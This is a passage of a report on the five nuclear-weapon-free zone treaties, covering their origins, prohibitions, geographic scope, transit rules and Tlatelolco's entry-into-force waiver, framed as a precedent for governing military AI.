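# Nuclear-weapon-free zones as a governance model: how the treaties work, why they have lasted, and what they offer for military AI

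## What nuclear-weapon-free zones are and how the five came about

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a region whose states have agreed by treaty to have no nuclear weapons on their territory and to have a system for checking that they comply. Five such treaties are in force. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) covers Latin America and the Caribbean, the Treaty of Rarotonga (1985) the South Pacific, the Treaty of Bangkok (1995) Southeast Asia, and the Treaty of Pelindaba (1996) Africa. Five Central Asian states signed the fifth treaty, which covers their region, at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, in 2006. Mongolia has a similar status without a regional treaty.

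Most of the states that made these agreements had no nuclear weapons and little power over the countries that did, but the agreements have lasted, the oldest for more than half a century. They are therefore an obvious precedent to study for anyone who wants a group of states to agree limits on military AI (AI that armed forces use for any purpose) without waiting for the great powers to act first.

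### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the build of a zone

The zones exist alongside a global treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons. In return, all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

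The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses safeguards to check that states without nuclear weapons keep their side of the bargain. Each state declares its nuclear material, and the agency audits the accounts, inspects the sites and monitors them with cameras and seals. Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of material from civilian use before anyone can make a bomb from it.

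Article VII of the NPT preserves the right of any group of states to conclude regional treaties assuring "the total absence of nuclear weapons in their respective territories". A region has a practical reason to conclude one. The NPT stops a non-nuclear member from acquiring a bomb, but governments dispute whether it also stops a nuclear-weapon state from stationing its own bombs on that member's soil. Potter, Spector and colleagues (2010) of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies point out that stationing bombs inside a zone would be a clear breach of the zone's treaty.

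Every zone consists of a treaty among the states of the region and protocols, which are short separate agreements for outside states to join. Nuclear-weapon states that join one protocol promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members, which diplomats call a negative security assurance. Another protocol is usually for outside powers that still govern territory in the region, such as France and the Netherlands in the Caribbean. The protocols are separate because, under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A region can therefore conclude the treaty alone, but it cannot compel outside governments to join the protocols.

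### What counts as a zone

The United Nations General Assembly adopted a general definition of a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1975, when the Treaty of Tlatelolco was still the only zone treaty. Under resolution 3472 B, a group of states must establish the zone by treaty "in the free exercise of their sovereignty", and the Assembly must recognise it. The treaty must require the total absence of nuclear weapons, include a procedure for drawing the zone's boundaries, and set up an international system of verification and control. Because the definition requires approval only from the Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, a zone can exist even if no nuclear-weapon state has joined its protocols.

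In 1999 the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all UN members, issued more detailed guidelines as non-binding recommendations. As Potter and colleagues summarize them, the proposal for a zone should come from within the region, and all the region's states should have a place in the negotiations and agree to the arrangement freely. The IAEA should verify compliance through comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. Peaceful nuclear energy remains lawful. Each member decides for itself whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit its ports and airfields, and the zone should be consistent with the international law of the sea.

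Under the guidelines, negotiators should also involve the nuclear-weapon states while drafting the treaty and its protocols, and those states should then respect the zone and give the promise not to attack. This conflicts a little with the principle that a zone is the region's own project, since a power whose signature everyone wants has some leverage over the text. Four of the five zone treaties were open for signature by 1999, so the guidelines mostly recorded what regions were already doing. Only the Central Asian states had the guidelines when they negotiated their final text.

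### Where the five zones came from

The idea of nuclear-weapon-free zones began in Europe. The Soviet Union proposed a Central European zone at the UN in 1956, and in 1958 the Polish foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed one covering Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states. Sweden, Finland and Romania later proposed their own. None of these proposals got past the Cold War deadlock, and prospects have not improved. The United Nations' *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025) compiles views from governments and institutes. In it, even Austria, which has banned nuclear weapons from its territory by constitutional law since 1999, wrote that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine a European zone may not be feasible for the foreseeable future.

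**Latin America and the Caribbean.** Costa Rica suggested a regional arms control agreement in 1958, and the Brazilian foreign minister Afonso Arinos de Melo Franco proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis that October, over Soviet missiles in Cuba, brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war and showed the rest of the region how easily it could become a battlefield. In April 1963, five Latin American presidents announced that they were ready to sign an agreement not to make, receive, store or test nuclear weapons or the devices that launch them. The UN General Assembly endorsed the plan that November with no votes against.

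Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who led the negotiations and later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his disarmament work, told the Assembly on that occasion that Latin America would hurry slowly. His own account, *El Tratado de Tlatelolco* (García Robles, 1967), describes the negotiations that followed. Seventeen republics met in Mexico City in November 1964 and created a preparatory commission, which grew to twenty-one members and held four sessions between March 1965 and February 1967. A working group had draft articles on inspection ready by mid-1965. Meanwhile, a negotiating committee asked the four nuclear powers then seated at the UN to respect the future zone, and approached the People's Republic of China separately in 1966. The question of when the treaty should take effect looked insoluble until the commission's coordinating committee found a formula in the last days of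 1966. The commission approved the text unanimously on 12 February 1967, at the Mexican foreign ministry in the Tlatelolco district, and opened it for signature two days later, more than a year before the NPT. Cuba was the last state in the region to join, in 2002.

**Africa.** France began testing nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara in 1960, while it was still fighting to keep Algeria. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) traces the African zone to those tests and to a fear that outside powers would draw newly independent states into their rivalry. In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, declared that its members were prepared to renounce nuclear weapons by treaty. The plan stalled for decades, partly because South Africa was secretly building a bomb. It revived after South Africa gave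 up its small arsenal and joined the NPT in 1991. The Treaty of Pelindaba, named after a South African nuclear research centre, opened for signature in Cairo in 1996 and took effect in 2009 with its twenty-eighth ratification.

**The South Pacific.** The United States, Britain and France all tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific, and islanders lived with the fallout. In 1975 the South Pacific Forum, the region's political association, endorsed a New Zealand proposal for a zone. The treaty opened for signature in 1985 at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands and took effect in 1986, after eight ratifications. The Pacific officials and experts whom Samuel and colleagues consulted named the Runit Dome in the Marshall Islands, a cracked concrete cap over waste from American tests, as a present danger to the region.

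**Southeast Asia.** No one had tested nuclear weapons in this region, but its governments wanted to stay out of other countries' conflicts. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a declaration calling for a "Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality" and endorsing the goal of a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The United States kept large bases in the Philippines, however, and drafting had to wait until American forces left in 1992. Ten states signed the treaty in Bangkok in December 1995, and it took effect in 1997.

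**Central Asia.** The Soviet Union's main nuclear test site lay near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Uzbekistan proposed a zone in 1993, soon after the five Central Asian republics became independent. Rivalries among the five and disagreement over how close to stay to Russia delayed agreement on a text until 2002. They signed the treaty at Semipalatinsk on 8 September 2006, and it took effect in 2009. The zone is the only one wholly in the Northern Hemisphere, and it borders both Russia and China (Asagiri, 2026, *Central Asia Marks 20 Years of Its Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone*). At a UN meeting in September 2025, Kazakhstan recalled the more than 450 nuclear tests at the Semipalatinsk site and voiced concern about introducing AI into nuclear weapon systems, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025), an American campaign group.

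These histories differ most in their pace. Latin America went from a presidential declaration to a finished treaty in under four years, while Africa took thirty-two years and Southeast Asia twenty-four. Potter and colleagues conclude that supporters of a zone should keep working on a proposal even when it has no chance, so that a text and a coalition are ready when politics shifts. The African and Southeast Asian cases fit that advice. Supporters of the zones did not bring about the end of the South African programme or the American departure from the Philippines, but they were ready when these happened. The advice has a survivorship bias, though. Iran and Egypt proposed a Middle Eastern zone in 1974 and Pakistan proposed a South Asian one in 1975, and neither zone exists after half a century of patience.

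### Who belongs

Published counts of the states in the zones differ, mostly because some writers count signatures and others count ratifications. A state that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join and takes on a limited duty not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. It becomes a party when it ratifies, normally after approval at home, and takes on the full obligations once the treaty is in force. The table uses Samuel and colleagues' April 2026 counts for Tlatelolco, Rarotonga and Pelindaba. The Bangkok count includes the ten original signatories, all of which ratified, but not Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025.

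| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Signatories | Parties | Overseeing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean) | 1967 | 1969 | 33 | 33 | OPANAL, a standing agency in Mexico City |
| Rarotonga (South Pacific) | 1985 | 1986 | 14 | 14 | Pacific Islands Forum Secretariat, with a consultative committee of the parties |
| Bangkok (Southeast Asia) | 1995 | 1997 | 10 | 10 | A commission of the parties within ASEAN, with an executive committee |
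| Pelindaba (Africa) | 1996 | 2009 | 53 | 43 | AFCONE, the African Commission on Nuclear Energy |
| Central Asian treaty | 2006 | 2009 | 5 | 5 | None; the parties hold yearly consultative meetings |
| **Total** | | | **115** | **105** | |

The common figure of 115 is the number of states that have signed the treaties. The treaties fully bind 105 states, because ten African governments have signed Pelindaba but not ratified it. Samuel and colleagues write "more than one hundred" in their executive summary, which is true on either count.

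They also write in their main text that 120 countries have decided to exclude nuclear weapons. Adding Mongolia to the 115 signatories gives only 116, so the other four are presumably states that lie inside a zone but have not signed, or that have some other non-nuclear status. The total that Potter and colleagues gave in 2010, 116 countries covered by zones, also cannot have been a count of parties, because Pelindaba had taken effect only the year before, with twenty-eight parties.

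### The new United Nations study

The UN has examined the zones comprehensively only once, in the 1970s. On 24 December 2024, the General Assembly ordered a second study in resolution 79/241. It asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of up to 25 experts to assess existing and potential zones and recommend ways to strengthen current zones and establish new ones, "including in the Middle East".

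According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Secretary-General invited experts from only fifteen states to join the group because of the UN's financial constraints. Ten come from states inside the five zones: Brazil and Mexico; Australia and New Zealand; Indonesia and Thailand; Egypt, Kenya and South Africa; and Kazakhstan. The other five come from Mongolia, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States is the only nuclear-weapon state without an expert in the group, which is a significant gap because it has still not ratified several of the protocols.

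The group's provisional timetable had three one-week sessions in New York, in December 2025, March 2026 and July 2026, and two shorter consultations at which any UN member could speak. The group could also draw on written views that sixteen governments, OPANAL, ASEAN and a number of research institutes had submitted by mid-2025. Samuel and colleagues wrote their report to contribute to the same process, and interviewed officials of every zone for it. The British government paid for the report, and Samuel had earlier been a special envoy of AFCONE, so the team knows the zones well but is not neutral about their value.

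On 6 May 2026, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told diplomats that the study was still under way. She called it "long overdue", since the first study dates from a time when only one zone existed (Nakamitsu, 2026, *Opening Remarks at Side Event*). The group's last session was due ten weeks later. As of early December 2026, it is not clear whether the group has delivered its study to the General Assembly.

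## What the treaties forbid, and where

All five treaties forbid their members to make, acquire, possess or test nuclear weapons, or to let another country keep such weapons on their soil. Negotiators in each region added further bans that reflected local history, chose their own wording for what they were banning, and drew their own boundary around the zone. Most later legal arguments about the zones are about those choices.

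### The bans and the additions

Article 1 of the Latin American treaty, in the amended text of OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), obliges each member to "prohibit and prevent" the testing, use, manufacture and acquisition of nuclear weapons in its territory, as well as their receipt, storage, installation and deployment. Members must also stay out of such activities anywhere else, so a member could not fund a bomb that another government builds abroad. The detailed ban on hosting weapons fits the experience of 1962, when the Soviet Union stationed its own missiles in Cuba.

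Later treaties cover most of that list with one word, "stationing". The Pacific Islands Forum's *South Pacific Nuclear Zone Treaty* (2024), a copy of the Rarotonga text, and the Centre for International Law's *1996 African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* (1996) define it in almost the same terms, and both include transporting weapons over land or inland waters. The definition in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Treaty on a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Central Asia* (2006) leaves transport out. ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* forbids members to transport nuclear weapons but does not oblige them to stop other states from doing so.

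In the table, "not named" means that a text does not mention the activity, although another ban may cover it in practice.

| | Tlatelolco | Rarotonga | Bangkok | Pelindaba | Central Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the ban | Nuclear devices suited to war | Any nuclear explosive device | Any nuclear explosive device, under the name "nuclear weapon" | Any nuclear explosive device | Any nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device |
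| Research | Not named | Not named | Not named | Banned | Banned |
| Development | Not named | Not named | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Making, acquiring, possessing | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Testing | Banned, with a disputed exception for peaceful explosions | Banned on members' territory | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Use | Banned | Not named | Banned | Not named | Banned on members' territory |
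| Hosting foreign weapons | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Radioactive waste | Not named | No dumping at sea | No dumping at sea or discharge into the air | No help with dumping in the zone | No disposal of other states' waste |
| Attacks on nuclear installations | Not named | Not named | Not named | Banned | Not named |

The gaps in the row on use matter little for a state acting alone, because a state that may not possess a nuclear weapon can hardly use one. They matter more for a state with a nuclear-armed ally. *Nuclear Weapon Free Zones and Banning Nuclear Weapons*, a 2014 paper by the British campaign group Article 36, compared the treaties and rated Rarotonga the weakest on assistance. Rarotonga's members promise not to help anyone make, acquire or test a nuclear device, but they make no such promise about helping an ally deploy or use one. Australia could therefore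 join the zone and remain allied with the United States, whose military doctrine allows for nuclear use.

The ban on research first appeared in the African treaty. The US State Department called it "a new element" in its clause-by-clause analysis, included in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols I and II to the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (2011). African states had a reason to ban research as well as manufacture. South Africa's weapons programme grew out of research in the early 1970s into nuclear explosives for mining and construction, and a treaty that begins at manufacture leaves years of such work lawful. However, the drafters did not define research, and much of the physics and engineering behind a bomb also has civilian uses. The ban is probably most useful once other evidence has exposed a programme, because the government can no longer defend itself by saying it was only doing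 research.

South Africa's history also explains a duty that neither Tlatelolco nor Rarotonga contains. In March 1993, South Africa revealed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear devices. The African drafting group, which included South Africa, then wrote Article 6. It requires members to declare any capability for making nuclear explosives, destroy devices they made before the treaty took effect, and destroy or convert the factories that made them. The IAEA and AFCONE, the African oversight commission, may check the work.

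Waste clauses also follow regional experience. According to the United Nations' *South Pacific nuclear free zone treaty (Treaty of Rarotonga)* (1987), the Pacific signatories chose the name "nuclear-free" over "nuclear-weapon-free" partly to keep radioactive waste out of the region. African members must apply the Bamako Convention, a treaty against importing hazardous waste into the continent, or at least use it as a guideline. Central Asian members promise to help clean up old test sites and uranium tailings. Latin America has no such clause. OPANAL's secretary-general told the news agency IPS (2012) that Caribbean and Central American worries about waste shipments were valid, but that the subject was not on OPANAL's agenda and its members disagreed about adding it.

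Only the African treaty forbids attacks on nuclear installations, whether with conventional or nuclear weapons. According to the analysis in the U.S. Senate document, the drafters worried most about strikes on reactors that could spread radiation across borders. The ban binds only the treaty's members, because none of the protocols for outside states includes the same promise. An attack by an outside state might still break other rules of international law.

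### What counts as a nuclear weapon

Article 5 of Tlatelolco defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" and has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The requirement of uncontrolled release excludes reactors, which release their energy slowly. The article also excludes any instrument that transports or propels the device, if it is separable from the device. Under this definition, a bomber is not a nuclear weapon, and neither is a missile with a detachable warhead.

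The presidents' declaration of 1963 and early drafts of the treaty covered launching devices, but the negotiators dropped these in 1966 in favour of a more concise technical definition. This was practical, since armed forces use aircraft and rockets for many purposes, and a ban on everything that could carry a bomb would have severely restricted ordinary defence. It also means that a member may lawfully own every part of a nuclear force except the warheads. The four later treaties do not cover launching devices either. However, Rarotonga, Pelindaba and the Central Asian treaty count unassembled and partly assembled devices as nuclear weapons, so a member cannot avoid the ban by keeping a bomb in pieces.

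The reference to warlike purposes caused more trouble. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers were promoting nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and harbours or to free underground gas, and some Latin American governments did not want to give up a technology that might prove valuable. Article 18 therefore allows members to set off peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons". A member must notify OPANAL and the IAEA in advance of the date, place and purpose of the explosion, the source and nature of the device, its expected force and the likely fallout. Officials from both agencies may watch the preparations and have unrestricted access to the area around the site.

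The same article requires such explosions to comply with Articles 1 and 5, which may cancel the permission. An explosive powerful enough to dig a harbour could also be used as a weapon, so any device that a member built would seem to be suited to war and therefore banned. Mexico and the United States read the treaty that way and held that, until someone invented an explosive with no military use, a member could at most invite a nuclear power to carry out the explosions. Brazil and Argentina thought that Article 18 must permit something, and concluded that members could build and explode their own devices for peaceful purposes. Paulo Wrobel, in a thesis published by FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation, writes that the right to such explosions became "a question of principle to Brazil" and connects it with the country's long opposition to the NPT.

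The drafting is poor because the text supports both readings. Two governments could ratify the same treaty while disagreeing about whether it let them build a nuclear explosive. India showed the danger in 1974, when it tested a device and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Brazil never put its reading into practice. It had ratified the treaty in January 1968, but the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1968) notes that Brazil did not waive the conditions for the treaty to take effect, so the treaty did not yet bind it. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil renounced all nuclear explosive devices in a bilateral agreement, reasoning that nobody could tell a peaceful device from a military one. The members of Tlatelolco later amended seven articles but did not change Articles 5 and 18, so the permission remains in the text.

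Later drafters closed the gap by banning nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose. According to a paper the United Nations (2015) circulated for that year's NPT conference, Rarotonga's members chose the term "nuclear explosive device" to show that they draw no line between military and supposedly peaceful devices. The African definition applies "irrespective of the purpose", and the Central Asian one covers both military and civilian purposes. Bangkok kept the older term "nuclear weapon" but left out the test of warlike characteristics, which has the same effect.

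The treaties could ban nuclear explosives themselves because every such device is dangerous whatever its owner intends, and civilian life can do without it. Few military uses of AI involve an object that drafters could ban so easily, because the same image-recognition software can sort parcels or pick targets.

### Where the bans apply

Members promise not to make or possess nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. The zone of application (the land, sea and air that a treaty covers) matters mainly for what members must prevent on their territory and for what outside powers promise in the protocols.

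Tlatelolco has two zones, one inside the other. The smaller consists of the members' territories, including their territorial seas, airspace and any other space over which they claim sovereignty under their own laws. The larger is a polygon whose boundary starts off the coast of North Carolina and runs out into the Atlantic and down to latitude 60° south. From there it crosses to longitude 115° west in the Pacific, turns north to the equator, and continues to a point between California and Hawaii before returning east. The polygon excludes the continental United States and its territorial waters, and it takes effect only when the region's states, the outside powers with territories there and all nuclear powers have met a set of conditions on joining and safeguards.

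Most of that area is high seas, where every country's ships may sail. López Lechuga (2023) argues that nobody can judge how effective the zones are without considering the law of the sea, and notes that some nuclear-weapon states responded to the inclusion of international waters with reservations about the zones' geographical reach.

The South Pacific zone runs from the equator to 60° south, where the Antarctic Treaty, which demilitarised that continent, takes over. Article 2 of the zone's treaty limits its application to "territory" within the zone unless a clause provides otherwise, and it preserves the freedom of the seas. Most of the zone's sea is therefore open to foreign warships carrying nuclear weapons. The ban on dumping waste, however, covers the sea throughout the zone.

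The Bangkok treaty's zone includes its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing and drilling but lacks full sovereignty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty of Bangkok*, this goes beyond what the other zones cover. That is true of the legal categories the treaty names, though Tlatelolco's polygon encloses far more ocean. The wider area adds little to the members' duty to keep foreign weapons out, because that duty applies only in their "territory", which the treaty defines without the shelves or economic zones. The area does matter for the rules on radioactive waste and for the protocol, in which nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons anywhere in the zone. The nuclear powers have objected to the inclusion of that sea area ever since.

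The African treaty extends no farther than the territorial sea and the waters within archipelagos. Its hardest boundary question concerns Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island that Britain governs, Mauritius claims, and the United States uses for a large military base. The treaty's map includes the island "without prejudice to the question of sovereignty". Britain declared that it accepted no obligations there, and the analysis in the U.S. Senate document concludes from British sovereignty that the treaty does not apply to American forces on the island. In May 2025 Britain signed an agreement to hand the Chagos Islands, including Diego Garcia, to Mauritius, which is a member of the zone, while keeping the base on a long lease. A transfer would remove the main basis for the American argument.

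Central Asia avoided most of these problems because it has no ocean coast. Its zone covers the five states' land, harbours, lakes, rivers and streams, and the air above them. Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan border the Caspian Sea, whose legal status was in dispute when they signed. The treaty does not affect any such dispute over waters.

### Why each state decides on transit

Transit means the passage or visit of foreign ships or aircraft that may carry nuclear weapons. The law of the sea lets ships cross another country's territorial sea without stopping if they do no harm there, a right called innocent passage. It gives ships and aircraft similar rights through international straits and along sea lanes in archipelagos such as Indonesia. A regional treaty cannot take these rights from outside states. But port calls, landings and flights over land need the host's permission, and the states in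 a region could agree always to refuse it.

None of the five treaties bans the transit of nuclear weapons. Rarotonga, Bangkok, Pelindaba and the Central Asian treaty let each member decide whether to allow it, and the Central Asian treaty extends this choice to transport by land. Tlatelolco has no transit clause. Rodriguez and Mendenhall, in *Nuclear weapon-free zones and the issue of maritime transit in Latin America*, trace that treaty to anxieties about the arms race that Latin American governments shared with the nuclear powers. Banning the powers' own ships from carrying nuclear weapons through the zone would have strained that common interest.

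The concession made great-power support possible but did not guarantee it, as the American case shows. Two of the seven American criteria for supporting a zone require that members stay free to admit nuclear-powered and nuclear-capable ships and aircraft, and that the zone not restrict navigation rights under international law. The State Department found that Pelindaba met all seven criteria, and told the Senate in 2011 that ratifying its protocols would require no change in American law, policy or practice. The United States has signed those protocols but has not ratified them.

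It also let governments with different defence policies join the same treaty. New Zealand has banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships by law since 1987, while Australia welcomes American warships without asking what they carry. Both comply with Rarotonga. A uniform ban on visits would probably have kept out Australia, the zone's largest state, and made the treaty a much smaller achievement.

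Critics object that a nuclear weapon on a ship visiting a harbour is as dangerous as one in a bunker. The United States neither confirms nor denies that a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons, so a host may not know what it has admitted. The U.S. Senate document says that a member of the African zone may accept such a visit and that other members have no basis in the treaty to object. The State Department also proposed a statement that "stationing" does not include temporarily unloading nuclear weapons or moving them from one carrier to another. Article 36 wanted a global treaty to ban transit through members' territory. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which most UN members adopted in 2017, bans stationing but has no clause on transit either, even though the states that adopted it had far stronger views than the zones' founders.

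### Nuclear submarines and visiting bombers

Under AUKUS, which Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. The plan has raised questions about Rarotonga's wording. *A New Era of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong et al., 2026) examines whether the zones can adapt as states without nuclear weapons develop such vessels. The collection includes a chapter by Ryan Musto on how the submarines challenge both the letter and the spirit of the treaties.

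The legal case for Australia's nuclear-powered submarines is that the Treaty of Rarotonga bans nuclear explosive devices, and a reactor is not one. On this reading, Australia would break the treaty if it armed a submarine with a nuclear warhead, but not if it powered the submarine with a reactor.

Opponents appeal to the treaty's purpose. The signatories called their zone "nuclear-free", and the submarines would bring in highly enriched uranium, which is bomb material, and eventually leave Australia with radioactive waste. These are serious policy objections, but the treaty's text gives them little support. The UN's 1987 account links the name to stationing, testing, waste and explosions of every kind, but not to naval propulsion. The waste clause concerns dumping at sea, so it does not stop Australia from storing a used reactor on land. The uranium creates a problem for inspectors, but that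 is a matter for safeguards rather than the ban on explosives.

A nuclear-powered submarine would be harder to justify in Latin America. Tlatelolco's members promise to use the nuclear material and facilities under their jurisdiction "exclusively for peaceful purposes", and Bangkok and the Central Asian treaty contain nearly the same promise. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine, and powering a warship is not peaceful in the ordinary sense of the word. Brazil's defenders can answer that Tlatelolco's preamble equates military denuclearization with keeping territories free of nuclear weapons, so "peaceful" need only exclude weapons. That reading is reasonable, but it requires more interpretation than Australia's.

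The promise covers only material under a member's own jurisdiction, so it does not apply to a foreign submarine in the Caribbean. The nuclear powers' promises under Tlatelolco's second protocol concern nuclear weapons, so an American submarine that runs on a reactor and carries only conventional arms would not breach them by being there, however threatening the region's governments found it.

American bombers in Australia are a harder case than the submarines. The United States has planned facilities for up to six B-52s at the Tindal air base in northern Australia. Some B-52s can carry nuclear missiles. Penny Wong, the Australian foreign minister, told the Senate in February 2023 that the Treaty of Rarotonga forbids stationing nuclear weapons but allows visits by foreign aircraft, and that Australia respects the American policy of neither confirming nor denying whether an aircraft carries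 nuclear weapons. On this reading, a bomber that comes and goes is a visitor. The treaty also permits the aircraft itself, because it is separable from any bomb it might carry.

The opposite reading starts from the definition of stationing, which includes "deployment". A continuous rotation of bombers through a base, with parking and maintenance facilities built for them, begins to look like a deployment even though each aircraft leaves after a few weeks. There would be a breach only if one of them carried a nuclear weapon, and American bombers have not routinely flown with nuclear weapons since 1968. But Australia has promised to prevent stationing, which is hard to do when it has agreed not to ask whether the aircraft are carrying nuclear weapons. Rarotonga doesn't limit the length of a visit or specify how many visits amount to stationing, so each government that hosts foreign forces has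 to decide what counts as stationing.

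## How the treaties took effect before everyone had joined

A zone treaty has to specify when its bans begin. If they begin after the first few ratifications, governments that join early give up an option that their neighbours keep. If they begin only when the whole region has joined, one reluctant government can delay them for everyone. Latin American negotiators disagreed about this in 1966. Mexico and most others wanted the treaty to apply among the states that ratified it, as treaties usually do. A smaller group led by Brazil wanted it to wait until the whole region had joined and the nuclear powers had promised to respect the zone. The compromise put both rules into one article and let each state choose between them.

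### Four conditions and a waiver

That article is now Article 29 (it was Article 28 until the amendments of 1992 renumbered the text). In the version that OPANAL publishes, it starts with Brazil's rule. The treaty enters into force among the states that have ratified it once four things have happened:

- every state of the region that existed when the treaty opened for signature has ratified it, apart from those caught up in certain old territorial disputes;
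- every outside state responsible for territory in the zone has ratified Protocol I, which extends the bans to that territory;
- every power that has nuclear weapons has ratified Protocol II, which contains the promise not to attack;
- the region's states have concluded safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

Nearly thirty governments had to act before these conditions were met, and any one of them could delay the rest. The article's second paragraph gives each signatory an "imprescriptible right", meaning one that never lapses, to waive some or all of the conditions for itself, either when it ratifies or later. If a state waives all four, the treaty binds it on the day it deposits its declaration of the waiver. If it waives only some, the treaty binds it once the others are met.

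If two neighbours ratify on the same day and only one attaches a full waiver, that state must immediately keep nuclear weapons off its territory, whatever the other does. It must open safeguards talks with the IAEA within 180 days of ratifying, and the agreement should take effect within eighteen months of the start of those talks. This duty remains even though the state has waived the condition on safeguards, because the waiver only means that it is not waiting for everyone else's agreements. The state must also report twice a year that no forbidden activity has occurred on its territory. In return, any nuclear power that has ratified Protocol II is bound by its promise not to attack the state, because the promise covers "Contracting Parties", which Article 2 defines as the states for which the treaty is in force.

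On Tuesday, the territory of the neighbour without a waiver is not yet part of the zone. The neighbour owes no reports or safeguards under the treaty, and the nuclear powers have promised it nothing. Its only obligation is the general duty not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. Buying a bomb would plainly violate that duty, but building a uranium enrichment plant and keeping inspectors out of it probably would not.

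The state with the waiver took a limited risk. A transitional article at the end of the treaty lets a state cancel its waiver, with immediate effect, on the same grounds as it could leave the treaty. Until the four conditions were complete, an early joiner that became worried could therefore leave within a day.

### Mexico and Brazil

Mexico ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco and waived its conditions for entry into force on 20 September 1967, according to the table of dates in OPANAL's *Status del Tratado de Tlatelolco, sus protocolos adicionales y sus enmiendas* (1996). El Salvador was the next state to do both, in April 1968, so for seven months the treaty bound only Mexico. Barbados became the eleventh state on 25 April 1969. Article 29 then required Mexico, which keeps the treaty's official records, to call a meeting to set up OPANAL.

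The main drawback of the waiver arrangement is that a government can take credit for ratifying and postpone the obligations indefinitely. Brazil ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in January 1968, earlier than any state except Mexico, but did not deposit the waiver that brought the treaty into force for Brazil until 30 May 1994. During the 1980s the Brazilian navy enriched uranium in a programme that the IAEA did not inspect, and the treaty gave nobody a right to complain.

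Brazil's eventual waiver was partial. Its text, printed in Brazil's official gazette, the Diário Oficial, in *Decreto Nº 1.246, de 16 de setembro de 1994* (1994), treats the two conditions on the protocols as already fulfilled. It waives the other two, which required ratification by the whole region and safeguards agreements. Brazil could hardly have insisted on ratification by the whole region, since Cuba had not even signed. Brazil's own safeguards agreement dates from 4 March 1994, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, so by May it had no objection to safeguards either.

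Article 29 also covers the case where a new nuclear power appears after the whole region has joined. A state that never waived the condition on nuclear powers may then ask to suspend the treaty for itself until the new power ratifies Protocol II. Brazil declared that condition fulfilled and did not waive it. On a literal reading, Brazil could therefore have asked for a suspension when North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006. It did not, and the clause now looks like a leftover from Brazil's position in 1966.

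A partial waiver can leave a state waiting for the treaty to take effect, as happened to Guyana. It ratified in January 1995, and in May 1996 it waived every condition except ratification by the whole region. Cuba had still not ratified, so the waiver had no effect, and Guyana had to waive that condition too in May 1997.

### Thirty-five years to completion

OPANAL's *Contribución del Organismo para la Proscripción de las Armas Nucleares* (2025), its submission to the new UN study, calls Article 29 innovative and credits the waiver with letting the treaty take effect state by state while the agency worked to bring in those that had not joined. That work took years, with Britain ratifying Protocol II in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union, the last of the five nuclear-weapon states, in January 1979.

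Ratification of Protocol I was not complete until 1992. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* lists Britain in 1969, the Netherlands in 1971, the United States in 1981 and France on 24 August 1992. France had signed in 1979 with a list of objections, reprinted in the Dutch official treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag tot verbod van kernwapens in Latijns-Amerika*, 1998). France held that its territories in the region were an integral part of the French Republic, and it refused to let the protocol restrict the passage of nuclear weapons through them on the way to other French territory. By the summer of 1992, French nuclear policy had changed more widely. France had suspended its nuclear tests in April, and it joined the NPT three weeks before ratifying the protocol.

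Argentina signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967 but did not ratify it at the time. Argentina and Brazil both objected to non-proliferation rules that subjected some countries to inspections while letting others keep nuclear weapons, and both wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions. They also worried that inspections would expose industrial secrets. The original text allowed the council of OPANAL, the treaty's agency, to order inspections with full access to places and data, and to send the findings to every party, the UN and the Organization of American States.

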